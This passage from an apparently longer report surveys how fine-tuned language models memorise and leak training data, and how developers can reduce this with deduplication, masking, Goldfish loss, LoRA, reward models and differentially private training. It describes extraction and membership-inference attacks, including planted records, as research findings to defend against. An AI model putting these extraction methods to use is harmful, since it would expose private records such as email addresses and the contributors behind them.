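Deleting a maths question from the SFT set has little effect if it was also in the pre-training data. A developer that trains its own base model can check for this overlap by comparing the two datasets, which takes modest computing resources. Yang and colleagues built an index for one billion documents in about 1.75 hours with a single process, not counting the time to compute the signatures. The index took up 128 bytes per document, so one for OLMo 2's 939,000 demonstrations would need about 120 megabytes. A company that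 fine-tunes someone else's model often can't make this comparison because it doesn't have the earlier training data.

The more serious drawback of deduplication is the loss of useful material. Developers often create many versions of a problem on purpose, so that the model learns the method rather than one answer. The tools that detect these versions can't distinguish useful ones from redundant ones. There is little direct evidence on how deleting them affects post-training, but evidence from pre-training gives reason for caution.

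Fang, Pouransari and colleagues (2025), in *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions*, trained models with 7 billion parameters on 138 billion tokens, which they selected from one web dataset in several ways. A random selection led to a score of 42.2 per cent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing gives 25. Deduplicating the dataset before making the selection lowered the score to 28.5. But duplicates weren't good in themselves, because a selection that preserved whole groups of them scored just 25.1. The likely explanation is that people copy good documents more often, so deduplication removed a signal of quality. Fang and colleagues got the best score, 46.0, by keeping one copy of each document that ranked highly on both a quality classifier and the number of copies. A developer can therefore avoid much of the cost by counting duplicates before deleting them.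 (Deduplication can also leak information of its own, as a later section explains.)

### Fewer passes over the data

Stopping training earlier saves computing and may reduce memorisation by limiting repetition, but choosing the version with the best task score doesn't prevent memorisation. Slack and Al Moubayed (2025), in *Early Detection and Reduction of Memorisation for Domain Adaptation and Instruction Tuning*, fine-tuned eight models with 1.4 to 70 billion parameters for up to eight passes, on at most 5,000 examples. After each pass, they gave the model between 12 and 20 tokens from a training example and checked whether it produced the next 20 exactly. Memorisation rose steeply in the first few passes, often well before the model performed best on its task.

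They also found that before a model could recite a passage exactly, its output usually shared many runs of four to six tokens with that passage. Using this overlap as an early warning, and stopping training when the average exceeded 20 per cent, reduced memorisation with minimal loss of performance. Alternatively, adding a loss term that accounts for these overlaps reduced memorisation by up to 40 per cent.

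Other experiments suggest that stopping early can reduce answer quality more. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports on models with 8 billion parameters trained on 5,000 examples. Their prediction error on held-out examples was lowest after about two passes, and by the eighth pass it had risen by 40 to 120 per cent on the harder tasks. But a judge that scored the models' answers rated them as good or better after eight passes, so a developer who stopped at two might lose some quality.

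The conflict is sharper for long reasoning demonstrations. In *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), repeating a small dataset kept improving results until the model had almost completely memorised it. After 16 passes, memorisation was nearly perfect whether the dataset had 200 examples or 3,200. The measure was the share of training tokens the model predicted correctly, which is a weaker test than reproducing a whole demonstration from scratch. Still, a developer training a reasoning model may have to choose between the best results and low memorisation. Slack and Al Moubayed's tasks included classification, short answers and summaries, which may explain why stopping early harmed their results so little.

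Accuracy on a test set does not reveal memorisation. In *Unveiling Over-Memorization in Finetuning LLMs for Reasoning Tasks* (2025), a model trained for 20 passes over the data still answered more than 70 per cent of test questions correctly, but its perplexity on the reference answers had risen to 16. On average, it was as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 16 equally likely ones. Developers who want to know how much a model has memorised therefore need to measure it directly.

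### Training on responses only

Developers already commonly mask the prompts so that the loss covers only the response. Furukawa and Oprea measured how much this reduces leakage. The table gives the percentage of training questions that they recovered almost word for word when nobody had planted records.

| Model and dataset | Before fine-tuning | Loss on all tokens | Loss on responses only |
|---|---|---|---|
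| Qwen2.5-7B, OpenMathInstruct-2 | 0.51 | 1.84 | 1.19 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, OpenMathInstruct-2 | 0.36 | 2.31 | 0.93 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, AceReason | 0.34 | 1.19 | 0.61 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, AceReason | 0.00 | 1.90 | 0.61 |

Masking reduced recovery by between 35 and 68 per cent. It also weakened the attack with 100 planted records. Recovery fell from 6.48 to 1.70 per cent for Qwen on the maths problems, and from 6.07 to 0.77 per cent for Llama on AceReason. Recovery by meaning also fell, but never to zero. Furukawa and Oprea didn't report whether masking changed the quality of the models' answers.

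Masking questions does not protect the responses, because the model still trains on them. If the valuable part of a record is the housing lawyer's letter and not the tenant's question, the letter is as exposed as before. Masking is more useful for sets of carefully written problems, but the protection is still incomplete because training on an answer can make its question more probable, as the first section explained.

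### Skipping scattered tokens

Goldfish loss applies a similar idea to any part of a text. Hans and colleagues introduced it in *Be like a Goldfish, Don't Memorize! Mitigating Memorization in Generative LLMs* (2024). The training program leaves a scattered selection of tokens out of the loss:

L = −(1 ÷ Σ gᵢ) × Σ gᵢ log P(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

Here gᵢ is 0 for a skipped token and 1 for every other token. The skipped tokens stay in the model's context, but the model isn't trained to predict them. When it later generates the passage, it is therefore more likely to get those tokens wrong, and one wrong token can make the rest of the text diverge from the original.

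Skipping a few tokens in training can make verbatim recitation rare, because the probability of reciting a passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If a model gives each token of a 50-token passage a probability of 0.99, it recites the passage about 60 per cent of the time. If training skips 12 of those tokens and the model gives each of them a probability of only 0.5, it recites the passage about once in 6,000 attempts.

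The program has to skip the same tokens every time the passage appears, or the model would eventually learn them all. It therefore decides whether to skip a token using a hash of the tokens just before it. This method resisted memorisation even when Hans and colleagues trained a model on the same documents 100 times. They point out that differential privacy, by contrast, fails when a document appears many times, a problem the next section discusses.

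Goldfish loss also reduced memorisation in larger models. *Positional Fragility in LLMs* (2025) compared models after they had seen passages from books 128 times. Given the first 50 tokens of a passage, an ordinary model with 8 billion parameters usually reproduced the next 500 with a ROUGE-L score above 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match in wording and order. With Goldfish loss, the scores stayed below 0.4. The Goldfish models skipped just 2 per cent of tokens and did about as well as the ordinary ones on standard benchmarks. *Democratizing AI* (2025) used a much higher rate of skipping, and exact recitation by models with 70 and 405 billion parameters fell to about the level for text outside the experiment's training set. Recitation rose slightly in the larger model, probably because it had already memorised some of the skipped tokens in pre-training. A developer who fine-tunes an existing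 model on data that overlaps with its pre-training would face the same problem.

Goldfish loss may be less effective in post-training for two reasons. First, it targets exact wording, but a model that fills a gap with a synonym and carries on still gives a rival a usable training example. Second, templated problems can defeat the hashing. In *Democratizing AI*, the program hashed the preceding 13 tokens. In the loan question, every word after the loan amount has at least one changeable number among the 13 words before it, so changing the numbers also changes the gaps. The model can then learn words from one version that it skipped in another. Replacing numbers with a placeholder before hashing might fix this, but none of these experiments tested it.

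### Training fewer weights

Full fine-tuning can adjust every weight in the model. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to some of them. If W₀ is the original table of weights in one layer, with d rows and k columns, the layer after training is

W = W₀ + αBA

where B has d rows and r columns, A has r rows and k columns, and α is a scaling factor. Training adjusts only A and B. For a layer with 4,096 rows and columns and r = 16, that means 131,072 numbers instead of almost 16.8 million, or 0.8 per cent. Many developers use LoRA because it needs less memory, and with so few numbers to adjust, the model may also have less room to store individual records.

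Wang and Li (2025), in *Leaner Training, Lower Leakage*, found much less copying of training data with LoRA than with full fine-tuning. They fine-tuned versions of GPT-2 on scientific papers for ten passes, generated 1,000 texts from each and ran them through a plagiarism detector. When every paper appeared 20 times in the dataset, more than half of the texts from the fully fine-tuned model contained paraphrased training material. With LoRA, the rate was close to zero, however often the papers appeared. They also found little close copying with LoRA when they used a looser test based on embeddings.

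Wang and Li report that LoRA performs only slightly worse than full fine-tuning, but their measure may have been too crude to detect a larger difference. On a dataset of medical conversations, they compared the models' answers with reference answers by counting shared words. The score was 0.208 before fine-tuning. After training on 10,000 examples, it was 0.214 with full fine-tuning and 0.213 with LoRA. Fine-tuning barely changed the score, so the score can't show whether LoRA learned as much as full fine-tuning. They also used the same learning rate for both methods, so LoRA may have memorised less partly because it learned less. Comparing models with equal performance would be fairer. Earlier research that Wang and Li mention did this and found that full fine-tuning and another kind of small adapter both leaked about equally little, though it used different measures.

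*Mitigating Unintended Memorization with LoRA in Federated Learning for LLMs* (2025) also found, in newer models, that LoRA reduced memorisation by up to a factor of ten with little loss of accuracy when several organisations trained a shared model without pooling their data. On a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, combining LoRA with Goldfish loss worked better than Goldfish loss alone, especially when the data contained duplicates. But training records can still be detected after training with LoRA. In the DPO experiment at the end of this section, a membership test on a model trained this way reached an AUC of 0.80.

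### How much each training stage memorises

The same examples can leak at very different rates depending on which stage of post-training uses them. Pappu, Porter and colleagues (2025) tested this with synthetic Python programs in *Measuring Memorization in RLHF for Code Completion*. They gave each model the beginning of an example and counted the example as memorised if the model's continuation matched the original by at least 90 per cent, measured by edit distance. They excluded examples that a model without this training could complete.

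Pappu and colleagues used one set of examples in which the model had to complete an ordinary line of code, and another in which it had to supply a fictional file path of the kind that might contain a person's name. The table compares training on the examples directly (SFT), using them to train a reward model that then guides reinforcement learning, and training directly on preferences with identity preference optimisation (IPO), a close relative of DPO.

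| Use of the examples | Model | Code memorised | File paths memorised |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | Gemini Nano-1 | 17.6% | 50% |
| Reward model, then reinforcement learning | Gemini Nano-1 | 0.9% | 0% |
| IPO | Gemma 2B | 18.2% | 0.6% |
| IPO | Gemma 7B | 19.5% | 0.6% |

Using a reward model leaks much less preference data because the language model never trains on the preferred text. It receives only a score for each of its own attempts, and a score contains very little information about the examples used to train the reward model. A developer with valuable preference data can reduce leakage by training a reward model instead of using a direct method, but this makes training more complicated and expensive.

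The comparison with IPO is less direct than it appears in the table, because those rows come from different models. In those rows, the same method memorised 18 per cent of one set and less than 1 per cent of the other, which shows how much the result depends on the content. The high SFT rate for file paths may partly reflect repetition, since each path appeared in about 15 examples. A rate of 0.9 per cent still amounts to about 32 of the roughly 3,560 code examples, which is a failure if one of them contained a secret.

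Reinforcement learning doesn't reliably erase what a model memorised earlier. Pappu and colleagues took a model that had memorised 319 code examples in supervised fine-tuning and continued with reinforcement learning on other data. Between 43 and 47 per cent of those examples remained memorised. For file paths, the result depended on the KL penalty, which discourages the model from moving far from its starting point. With a strong penalty, the model still produced the memorised paths 54.8 per cent of the time, the same rate as before. With a very weak one, the rate fell to 12.6 per cent. But weakening the penalty is risky. In another experiment with the same weak setting, the model ended up answering every prompt with a single "#".

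Pappu and colleagues also found that models memorised fewer than 0.5 per cent of reinforcement-learning prompts after 70 passes. They checked only the continuation the model produced by choosing the most likely token at each step, a stricter test than the one Barbero and colleagues used when they extracted exact copies of questions from Open-Reasoner-Zero. A question it misses can still appear once in 100,000 random samples, roughly the rate Barbero and colleagues estimated for some questions, so low memorisation on this test doesn't rule out extraction by an attacker who draws many samples.

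### Later training can expose earlier data

Reinforcement learning can also make data that a model has already memorised easier to extract. In *Reinforcement Learning on Benign Facts Amplifies Leakage of Memorized Private Data*, Zhang and Mireshghallah (August 2026) trained three models on 1,052 questions about harmless facts, such as people's birthdays, and rewarded correct answers. None of the questions contained email addresses. Before and after this training, they gave the models the names of 200 people from the Enron corpus, a public collection of the company's emails, and asked for their addresses. They excluded addresses that anyone could guess from the name.

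DeepSeek-V3.1 produced 31 of the 200 addresses before the training and 74 afterwards. The number rose from 10 to 27 for Qwen3.5-397B and from 1 to 10 for the much smaller Qwen3-8B. The models weren't simply guessing more. Qwen3-8B never produced any addresses the researchers invented for 100 fictional people, and when DeepSeek-V3.1 listed addresses freely, the share of real ones stayed at 82 per cent.

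Ordinary release tests would probably have missed the change. In the smallest model, scores on a short version of MMLU showed no sustained decline. Refusals fell by about five percentage points in the two Qwen models and not at all in DeepSeek-V3.1, where the increase in leaked addresses was largest. Leaks probably increased because rewarding factual recall improves access to everything a model has memorised, including facts it rarely produced before.

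Zhang and Mireshghallah report the checkpoint that leaked most for each model, and they tested only email addresses from pre-training. It is not known whether the same training would expose post-training records. Other kinds of training can also increase leakage. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026), fine-tuning models only on Haruki Murakami's books made them recite more text from books by other authors. Across all the paper's experiments, the share of a book that researchers could recover was 2.5 to more than 15 times as high as for a standard version of GPT-4o.

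These findings and the experiments by Pappu and colleagues mean that a leakage test run after SFT can soon be out of date. Further training may hide some records and expose others, so the developer needs to test the model it plans to release.

### Adding privacy comparisons to DPO data

Another proposal is to use preference data to train a model to withhold private information. *Balancing Privacy, Utility, and Safety in LLM Alignment through Preference Optimization* tested this in August 2026 by adding artificial comparisons to a DPO dataset, in which the preferred response withholds an invented private identifier and the rejected response reveals it. The researchers added 269, 538 or 1,076 of these to 1,000 ordinary comparisons about helpfulness and harmlessness. They trained two small Gemma models, with 270 million and 2 billion parameters, for 100 steps each.

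The identifiers served as canaries, artificial records that researchers plant to measure leakage. Both models became less likely to produce the hidden part of an identifier as the number of privacy comparisons rose. In the larger model, the average log-probability per token fell from −7.3 to between −11.8 and −31.9. Accuracy on helpfulness comparisons hardly changed. Accuracy on harmlessness comparisons fell from 46.1 to 42.7 per cent in the smaller model, but showed no consistent trend in the larger one.

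The canary result is weak evidence that the model would protect information in other records, such as a tenant's address. The test used the same 100 identifiers as the privacy comparisons, and the baseline model had never seen any of them. Because DPO lowers the relative probability of rejected responses, the experiment mostly shows that a model can learn not to produce particular strings that appeared in those responses.

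The membership test comes closer to answering that question, and its results are mixed. On a mixture of all the training comparisons, the AUC fell from 0.80 to around 0.6 in the larger model. Much of that drop may come from the privacy comparisons, which were hard to identify as training data. For the helpfulness comparisons alone, the AUC fell from 0.82 to 0.66 with the smallest amount of privacy data, but returned to 0.81 with the largest. Even the initial improvement could be because every model trained for the same number of steps, so adding privacy comparisons left fewer steps for the ordinary ones.

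The researchers didn't try to extract any data, and they state that the method has no formal guarantee against extraction and hasn't been shown to defend against it. An attacker with the weights could also try to remove the model's discretion through further training.

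## What does differentially private fine-tuning guarantee, and what does it cost?

Differentially private fine-tuning guarantees that no single record has much influence on the finished model. Whatever attackers do with the model, they can learn little more about a record than they could from a model trained without that record. The method reduces accuracy and requires more memory and computing time. Its protection also weakens quickly when the same material appears in several records.

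### The definition

Take two datasets, D and D′, that are identical except that D also contains the housing lawyer's letter. Training involves chance, for example in which records the program picks at each step, so either dataset could lead to many different models. A training method M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every pair of datasets that differ in one record and every set S of possible models,

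P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ exp(ε) × P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ

Here exp(ε) is e, about 2.718, raised to the power ε. S might be the set of models that reveal the tenant's address when asked. If training without the letter almost never produces such a model, training with it must rarely do so either. How rarely depends on epsilon (ε), and a smaller value means a stronger guarantee. Delta (δ) is a small allowance for exceptions. *Empirical Privacy Variance* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) sets it to n^(−1.1) for a dataset of n records, which would be about one in 3.7 million for OLMo 2's 939,000 demonstrations.

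The guarantee covers the weights, and it holds even if other contributors planted records or the base model has a backdoor. Later training on other data can't weaken it, which matters because ordinary training can expose what a model memorised earlier. But if two stages of training use the same record, their ε values add, as Chen, Tang and colleagues (2025) note in *Improved Algorithms for Differentially Private Language Model Alignment*. For example, SFT at ε = 4 followed by preference training at ε = 4 on the same records gives a total ε of 8.

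### One step of private training

Most developers who want this guarantee use differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD). Ordinary training moves the weights along the gradient, the direction that most improves the model's predictions, averaged over a batch of records. DP-SGD computes that average differently.

Consider a toy model with just two weights. The program first computes a separate gradient for each record in the batch. Suppose the lawyer's letter has the gradient (3, 4), which has length 5, and a routine loan question has the gradient (0.3, −0.4), which has length 0.5. The program then clips each gradient to a maximum length C. If C is 1, it shrinks the letter's gradient to (0.6, 0.8) and leaves the loan question's gradient alone. It adds up the clipped gradients, adds random noise to each weight's total, and divides by the number of records in the batch, B:

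g = (1 ÷ B) × [Σ gᵢ ÷ max(1, ‖gᵢ‖ ÷ C) + noise]

The noise follows a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σC. Clipping ensures no record can shift the sum by more than C, and the noise makes a shift of that size hard to detect. Privacy accounting calculates the total ε from σ, the number of training steps and the share of the dataset in each batch.

Batch size matters much more than in ordinary training, because the program adds the same amount of noise to each batch whatever its size. With σ and C both equal to 1, the noise in each weight's average gradient has a standard deviation of 0.016 for a batch of 64 records and 0.0002 for a batch of 4,096.

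However, larger batches include each record in more of the steps, so the program needs a larger σ to reach the same ε. This makes small, expensive datasets the hardest to protect this way. A batch of 4,096 would contain any given record from OLMo 2's SFT set in 0.4 per cent of steps, compared with 41 per cent for a set of 10,000 reinforcement-learning tasks.

### What ε means for an attacker

Suppose an attacker thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the lawyer's letter was in the training data. Studying the model can multiply the odds by at most exp(ε), if we ignore δ. The attacker's certainty can therefore rise to at most

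p = exp(ε) ÷ (1 + exp(ε))

Under pure ε-differential privacy, an attacker who initially sees a 50 per cent chance that a record was in the training data can become at most about 73 per cent certain for ε = 1 and 99.97 per cent certain for ε = 8. If the initial chance is one in 1,000, the limit for ε = 8 falls to about 75 per cent.

Extraction is harder because the attacker must find the secret rather than confirm a guess. Che, Xu and Yuan (2026), in *Memorization Is Not Extraction*, prove that if an attacker could guess a secret with probability κ before seeing the model, the model can raise that probability to at most exp(ε) × κ + δ. The table applies both limits, again ignoring δ, to a record that appears once and one that appears three times. In the last two columns, the attacker would guess the secret once in a million attempts without the model.

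| ε | Highest certainty, one copy | Highest certainty, three copies | Chance of extraction, one copy | Chance of extraction, three copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 57.4% | 1.1 in a million | 1.3 in a million |
| 1 | 73.1% | 95.3% | 2.7 in a million | 20 in a million |
| 2 | 88.1% | 99.8% | 7.4 in a million | 403 in a million |
| 5 | 99.3% | over 99.99% | 148 in a million | No useful limit |
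| 8 | 99.97% | over 99.99% | 2,981 in a million | No useful limit |

### Repeated records and the unit of protection

The columns for three copies follow from the definition, which compares datasets that differ in a single record. Removing all three copies of the letter changes three records, so we have to apply the definition three times, and the guarantee weakens from ε to about 3ε. For k copies it weakens to about kε, and δ grows as well.

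This rule is slightly pessimistic. For three copies at ε = 1, it puts an attacker who starts from even odds at 95.3 per cent. Che and colleagues derived an exact limit on how often such an attacker can be right on average, which is 90.1 per cent in this case. The difference is too small to make the guarantee useful for a record with many copies, so developers who use DP still need to remove duplicates. Multiple passes over the dataset are less of a problem because the privacy accounting already includes them.

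Deduplication doesn't help if one person contributed many different records. If the lawyer wrote 200 letters and the developer trained with ε = 1 per record, the guarantee for all her letters together is only about ε = 200, which is too weak to be useful. The developer can instead protect each contributor's records as a unit, by combining all of a contributor's gradients in a batch and clipping the result as if it came from one record.

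Protecting all of a contributor's examples together, instead of each example separately, provides the guarantee most contributors would probably expect. But it makes the dataset much smaller for the purposes of DP, because its size is then the number of people, not the number of examples (McKenna, Huang and colleagues, 2025, *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*). If 2,000 contractors wrote OLMo 2's 939,000 demonstrations, training would have to hide each contractor among 2,000, which takes far more noise for the same ε.

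The unit of privacy can also be smaller than a document. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues, 2026) protected sequences of 512 tokens, so a long article counted as several units. An ε value therefore means little unless the developer also states the unit it protects.

### What private fine-tuning costs in accuracy

In November 2026, Noor, Lyu and Jiang published *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, which compares private and ordinary fine-tuning under matched conditions. They used LoRA to train four small models on 75,000 examples of three tasks: sorting news by topic, judging how two sentences relate logically, and listing the personal details in a text. They also planted 8,450 records containing email addresses and phone numbers. The table gives the scores for ordinary training and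 for DP-SGD at ε = 5. Random guessing would score 25 per cent on news topics and about 33 per cent on sentence pairs.

| Base model | News topics, ordinary → private | Sentence pairs, ordinary → private | Personal details (F1), ordinary → private |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 89.9 → 77.8 | 78.8 → 47.4 | 98.9 → 78.9 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 90.1 → 83.3 | 86.5 → 73.8 | 99.3 → 82.8 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 89.6 → 74.7 | 74.6 → 58.0 | 96.7 → 74.5 |
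| VaultGemma-1B | 88.7 → 47.8 | 54.1 → 32.4 | 96.5 → 63.4 |

These losses are large, but they're probably larger than a developer who tunes private training well would see. To keep the comparison fair, Noor and colleagues used the same learning rate, number of passes and batch size of 64 with and without privacy. A batch of 64 is very small for DP-SGD, so the noise had more effect than necessary.

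Ramesh and colleagues found smaller average losses in a larger model, but the losses affected its factual knowledge. They fine-tuned GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters, on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles, including 124 on AI and 231 on science that were not in its pre-training data. They then asked it to write articles on those AI and science topics and used an automated checker to measure what share of its claims were correct.

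| Model | Articles on AI | Articles on science |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 32.9% | 52.1% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 37.7% | 56.1% |
| Private, ε = 16 | 33.8% | 53.6% |
| Private, ε = 8 | 31.6% | 53.5% |

Ordinary fine-tuning raised accuracy on AI by 4.8 percentage points, to 37.7 per cent. With private fine-tuning at ε = 8, accuracy was 31.6 per cent, so the improvement disappeared. Human reviewers also found more false and unsupported claims in the private model's better articles. Perplexity, the usual measure of success in this field, would not have revealed the problem, because on many science topics the private model had lower perplexity than the ordinary one even though it got more facts wrong.

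Noise can prevent a model from learning rare facts. In another experiment, Ramesh and colleagues trained GPT-2 on invented facts that appeared between one and 60 times per pass, for 15 passes. Without differential privacy, the model learned facts that appeared once per pass. At ε = 30, it learned only facts that appeared 60 times per pass, and at ε = 13 or below it learned none. The experiment used only 30 distinct facts, so the noise was unusually strong relative to the data, and a larger dataset should give better results. Even so, a developer who pays experts for demonstrations of rare knowledge could lose much of their value.

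### Model size, memory and time

Larger models don't reliably reduce the loss of usefulness. *SynBench* (2025) fine-tuned Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, with and without differential privacy, and measured how useful their synthetic text was. Larger models generally did better without privacy, but not consistently with it. On one dataset, the smallest private model was best at every ε of 4 or below.

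One reason may be that DP-SGD adds noise to every weight it trains, so the total length of the noise grows with the square root of the number of weights, while the maximum length of the clipped gradient stays the same. LoRA helps because it trains fewer weights. If it trains 0.8 per cent of them, as in the example in the previous section, the noise is about 11 times shorter. *DP-SelFT* (2026) goes further by selecting which weights to train, using privately generated synthetic data so that the selection doesn't require repeated access to the real records. The paper still describes substantial losses as common in private fine-tuning.

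Clipping also uses more memory than ordinary training because it needs a separate gradient for each record. For a model with 7 billion weights at two bytes each, one record's gradient is 14 gigabytes, so a batch of 64 would need almost 900 gigabytes. Using LoRA to train only 0.8 per cent as many weights would reduce that to about 7 gigabytes.

Another solution, ghost clipping, calculates the length of each record's gradient without storing the gradient itself, then scales that record's contribution to the loss. According to *Efficient DP-SGD for LLMs with Randomized Clipping* (2026), this brings the computing resources needed closer to those of ordinary training. The paper proposes a variant that estimates the lengths from random projections. Ghost clipping can still add computing time. *FlashDP* (2025) points out that such methods in effect calculate each record's gradient twice, and proposes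 combining the operations to avoid this.

### Scaling laws and VaultGemma

The most systematic evidence on how much computation differentially private training needs comes from pre-training. McKenna and colleagues trained BERT models, which learn to fill in missing words, at sizes from 4.5 million to 778 million parameters and at 18 noise levels. They used the results to predict the best way to divide a given amount of computation among model size, batch size and number of steps.

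McKenna and colleagues found that, for the same amount of computation, the best private model was typically at least ten times smaller than the best ordinary one. With 10²² arithmetic operations, it had about 100 million parameters instead of 10 billion. For ε between 1 and 10, a good ratio for private training was typically between 1,000 and 100,000 tokens per parameter, compared with the usual recommendation of 20 for ordinary training.

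Extra computation eventually stopped helping unless the dataset or ε grew too. With 100 million contributors and ε = 1, this happened at around 10²⁰ operations. Training a billion-parameter model optimally would require an estimated 10²³ operations, data from about a billion people and an ε of about 10. Choosing the right configuration could reduce the computation needed by a factor of 5 to 100 compared with standard configurations.

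McKenna and colleagues leave open whether the same laws apply to fine-tuning. The requirements are presumably much lower, because the model already has most of its abilities and doesn't need to learn grammar, for example, from noisy gradients. The general relationship between batch size, dataset size and noise should still hold whatever the model is learning, because it follows from the privacy accounting.

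Google used a version of these laws to build VaultGemma, a model with a billion parameters. In *VaultGemma* (2025), Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues report a guarantee of ε at most 2 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens, which covers only pre-training. They trained the model on 2,048 specialised chips for 100,000 steps, with about 518,000 sequences in each batch. That comes to about 53 trillion tokens, or 53,000 per parameter.

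| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B (ordinary training) | GPT-2 1.5B (2019) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-E, easy science questions | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag, choosing a plausible continuation | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| TriviaQA, factual questions | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Sinha and colleagues conclude that private training produces models about as useful as non-private models from roughly five years earlier. They gave VaultGemma the first 50 tokens of about a million training samples, compared its next 50 tokens with the originals, and detected no memorisation. All the earlier Gemma models they tested had memorised some text. But the guarantee treats repeated sequences as separate units, and the training mixture could include a document up to seven times. For a document included seven times, the limit on privacy loss (ε) rises from 2 to about 14.

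Fine-tuning VaultGemma without DP leaves the fine-tuning data unprotected. When Noor and colleagues did this, the model revealed 45.8 per cent of the email addresses and phone numbers that appeared 50 times in that data. The other base models revealed more, but VaultGemma performed worst on the sentence task and had the largest losses on two of the three tasks when they added DP.

### Models with the same ε can leak differently

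ε is an upper limit on leakage, and models with the same ε can leak very different amounts. Hu and colleagues showed this by fine-tuning Llama-2-7b on TOFU, a set of invented author profiles, with 60 combinations of batch size, number of steps and learning rate. They adjusted the noise to give every combination the same ε, and kept only models that achieved at least 90 per cent of the largest improvement on held-out text. They then asked each model which genre each author wrote in.

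On a version of the dataset expanded to four times as many records by paraphrasing, the results at ε = 8 ranged from models that revealed almost nothing to models that gave the right genre for more than 80 per cent of authors. This doesn't contradict the guarantee, because a genre is easy to guess and the paraphrases repeat the same fact in separate records, which makes the formal limit for that fact much weaker than ε = 8. But the limit was equally weak for all the models, so it can't explain why some leaked so much more than others.

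Training settings explain part of the variation in leakage. Higher learning rates, more steps and larger batches all increased leakage, with learning rate having the strongest effect. For the same total compute, a large batch with fewer steps leaked less than a small batch with more steps. Developers usually choose the settings that give the best performance at a given ε, but Hu and colleagues found that the settings usually recommended for this also increase leakage. Leakage varied more for larger models, larger datasets and higher values of ε.

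So a developer can't test one model at ε = 8, find that it leaks little, and assume that another model at ε = 8 or even ε = 4 is safe. A regulator who set a maximum ε from such tests would have the same problem. Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, prefer a different number, μ, which compares the attacker's task to telling apart two bell curves whose centres are μ apart. μ often describes the privacy of DP-SGD more accurately than ε does, but Hu and colleagues warn that such measures may still miss the effect of the learning rate. An audit with canaries also did not predict which of Hu and colleagues' models leaked most.

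The published ε may also be too low. Accounting methods often assume that the program draws each batch at random, but many programs shuffle the dataset and work through it in order, so the calculation can underestimate the privacy loss. Hu and colleagues shuffled their data but used accounting that assumes random draws, which they describe as common. They also didn't count the privacy loss from trying many settings on the same private data, which is another common omission.

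### Is a large ε worth having?

Many developers would have to choose between a large ε and a model too inaccurate to use. Direct attempts at extraction suggest that ε = 8 gives more protection than the certainty formula guarantees, which is almost none.

Noor and colleagues planted 800 different email addresses and phone numbers in the training data, each between one and 50 times, then prompted the trained models with the text that preceded each one. After ordinary training, Llama-3.2-1B reproduced 64 per cent of the secrets that appeared ten times and 95 per cent of those that appeared 20 times. Clipping without noise delayed the leaks, but the same model still reproduced every secret that appeared 50 times. With DP-SGD at ε = 5, none of the four models reproduced any secrets in 9,600 tests. Drawing ten random samples for each secret also recovered nothing, as did tests at ε = 3 and ε =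 8.

The formal guarantee can't explain this result at 50 copies, because ε = 5 becomes about 250. The noise evidently gave more protection than the theory guarantees, at least against this attack. However, the attack drew only ten samples per secret, whereas Barbero and colleagues drew a million outputs from OLMo 2. The private models were also worse at the task of finding personal details, so they may have leaked less partly because they learned less.

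The theory is also less discouraging about extraction than about membership inference. Suppose an attacker's best guess at a passage from the lawyer's letter has a one in 2¹⁰⁰ chance of being right. At ε = 8, the result by Che and colleagues implies that an attacker with a million guesses has less than a 1 per cent chance of including the passage, apart from δ, even if the dataset contains up to six copies of it. Even a large ε can therefore protect long, unusual text from verbatim extraction, though it does little to hide whether the text was in the dataset. It gives much weaker protection to short or predictable secrets, such as a diagnosis the attacker has already narrowed down to ten possibilities.

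Marek, Rossi and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models* that developers need an ε below 0.1. They fine-tuned Pythia 1B privately on several datasets and ran a strong membership attack. At ε = 8, the attack's average AUC was 0.73 for data unlike the model's pre-training text and 0.78 for similar data.

There are two reasons to doubt that conclusion. First, the attack uses a second model, trained in the same way on another part of the same private dataset, which an outsider would rarely have. A simpler attack that used only the public base model for comparison averaged 0.51 and 0.55, close to guessing. Second, the benchmark reports averages of 0.61 and 0.64 at ε = 0.1, which are higher than the guarantee allows. The formula for the attacker's highest certainty also gives the highest possible AUC, about 0.53 at that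 level. Part of the signal must therefore come from something other than leakage from a model that meets the guarantee, such as differences between the groups of texts or a flaw in the accounting. The same problem may have inflated the results at ε = 8.

The evidence supports using a moderate ε rather than no DP to stop extraction of rare, sensitive records, but it doesn't show that ε = 8 is safe. A developer who has to show that nobody can detect a person's presence in the data needs an ε near 1 or below, with the person as the unit of protection, and may have to accept a much weaker model. In either case, the developer should test the finished model, because ε alone doesn't determine how much it leaks.

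### DP does not protect patterns that many records share

DP limits the influence of any one record, but the model can still learn patterns that appear in thousands of records. Private training would have no purpose if it couldn't. If the dataset contains 1,000 versions of the loan question, removing one makes almost no difference to whether the model learns to calculate simple interest. The same applies to the layout of the lawyer's letters, a house style for refusing unsafe requests, or a way of breaking down hard problems that every demonstration uses.

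This makes DP well suited to keeping individual records secret but poorly suited to protecting the value of a dataset. A tenant's address that appears in one letter gets the full protection, while the skill the developer paid for gets very little. The developer wants the model to have that skill, and a rival may be able to copy it from the model's answers. Noise can reduce how well the model learns the skill, but this also makes the model worse for the developer's own customers.

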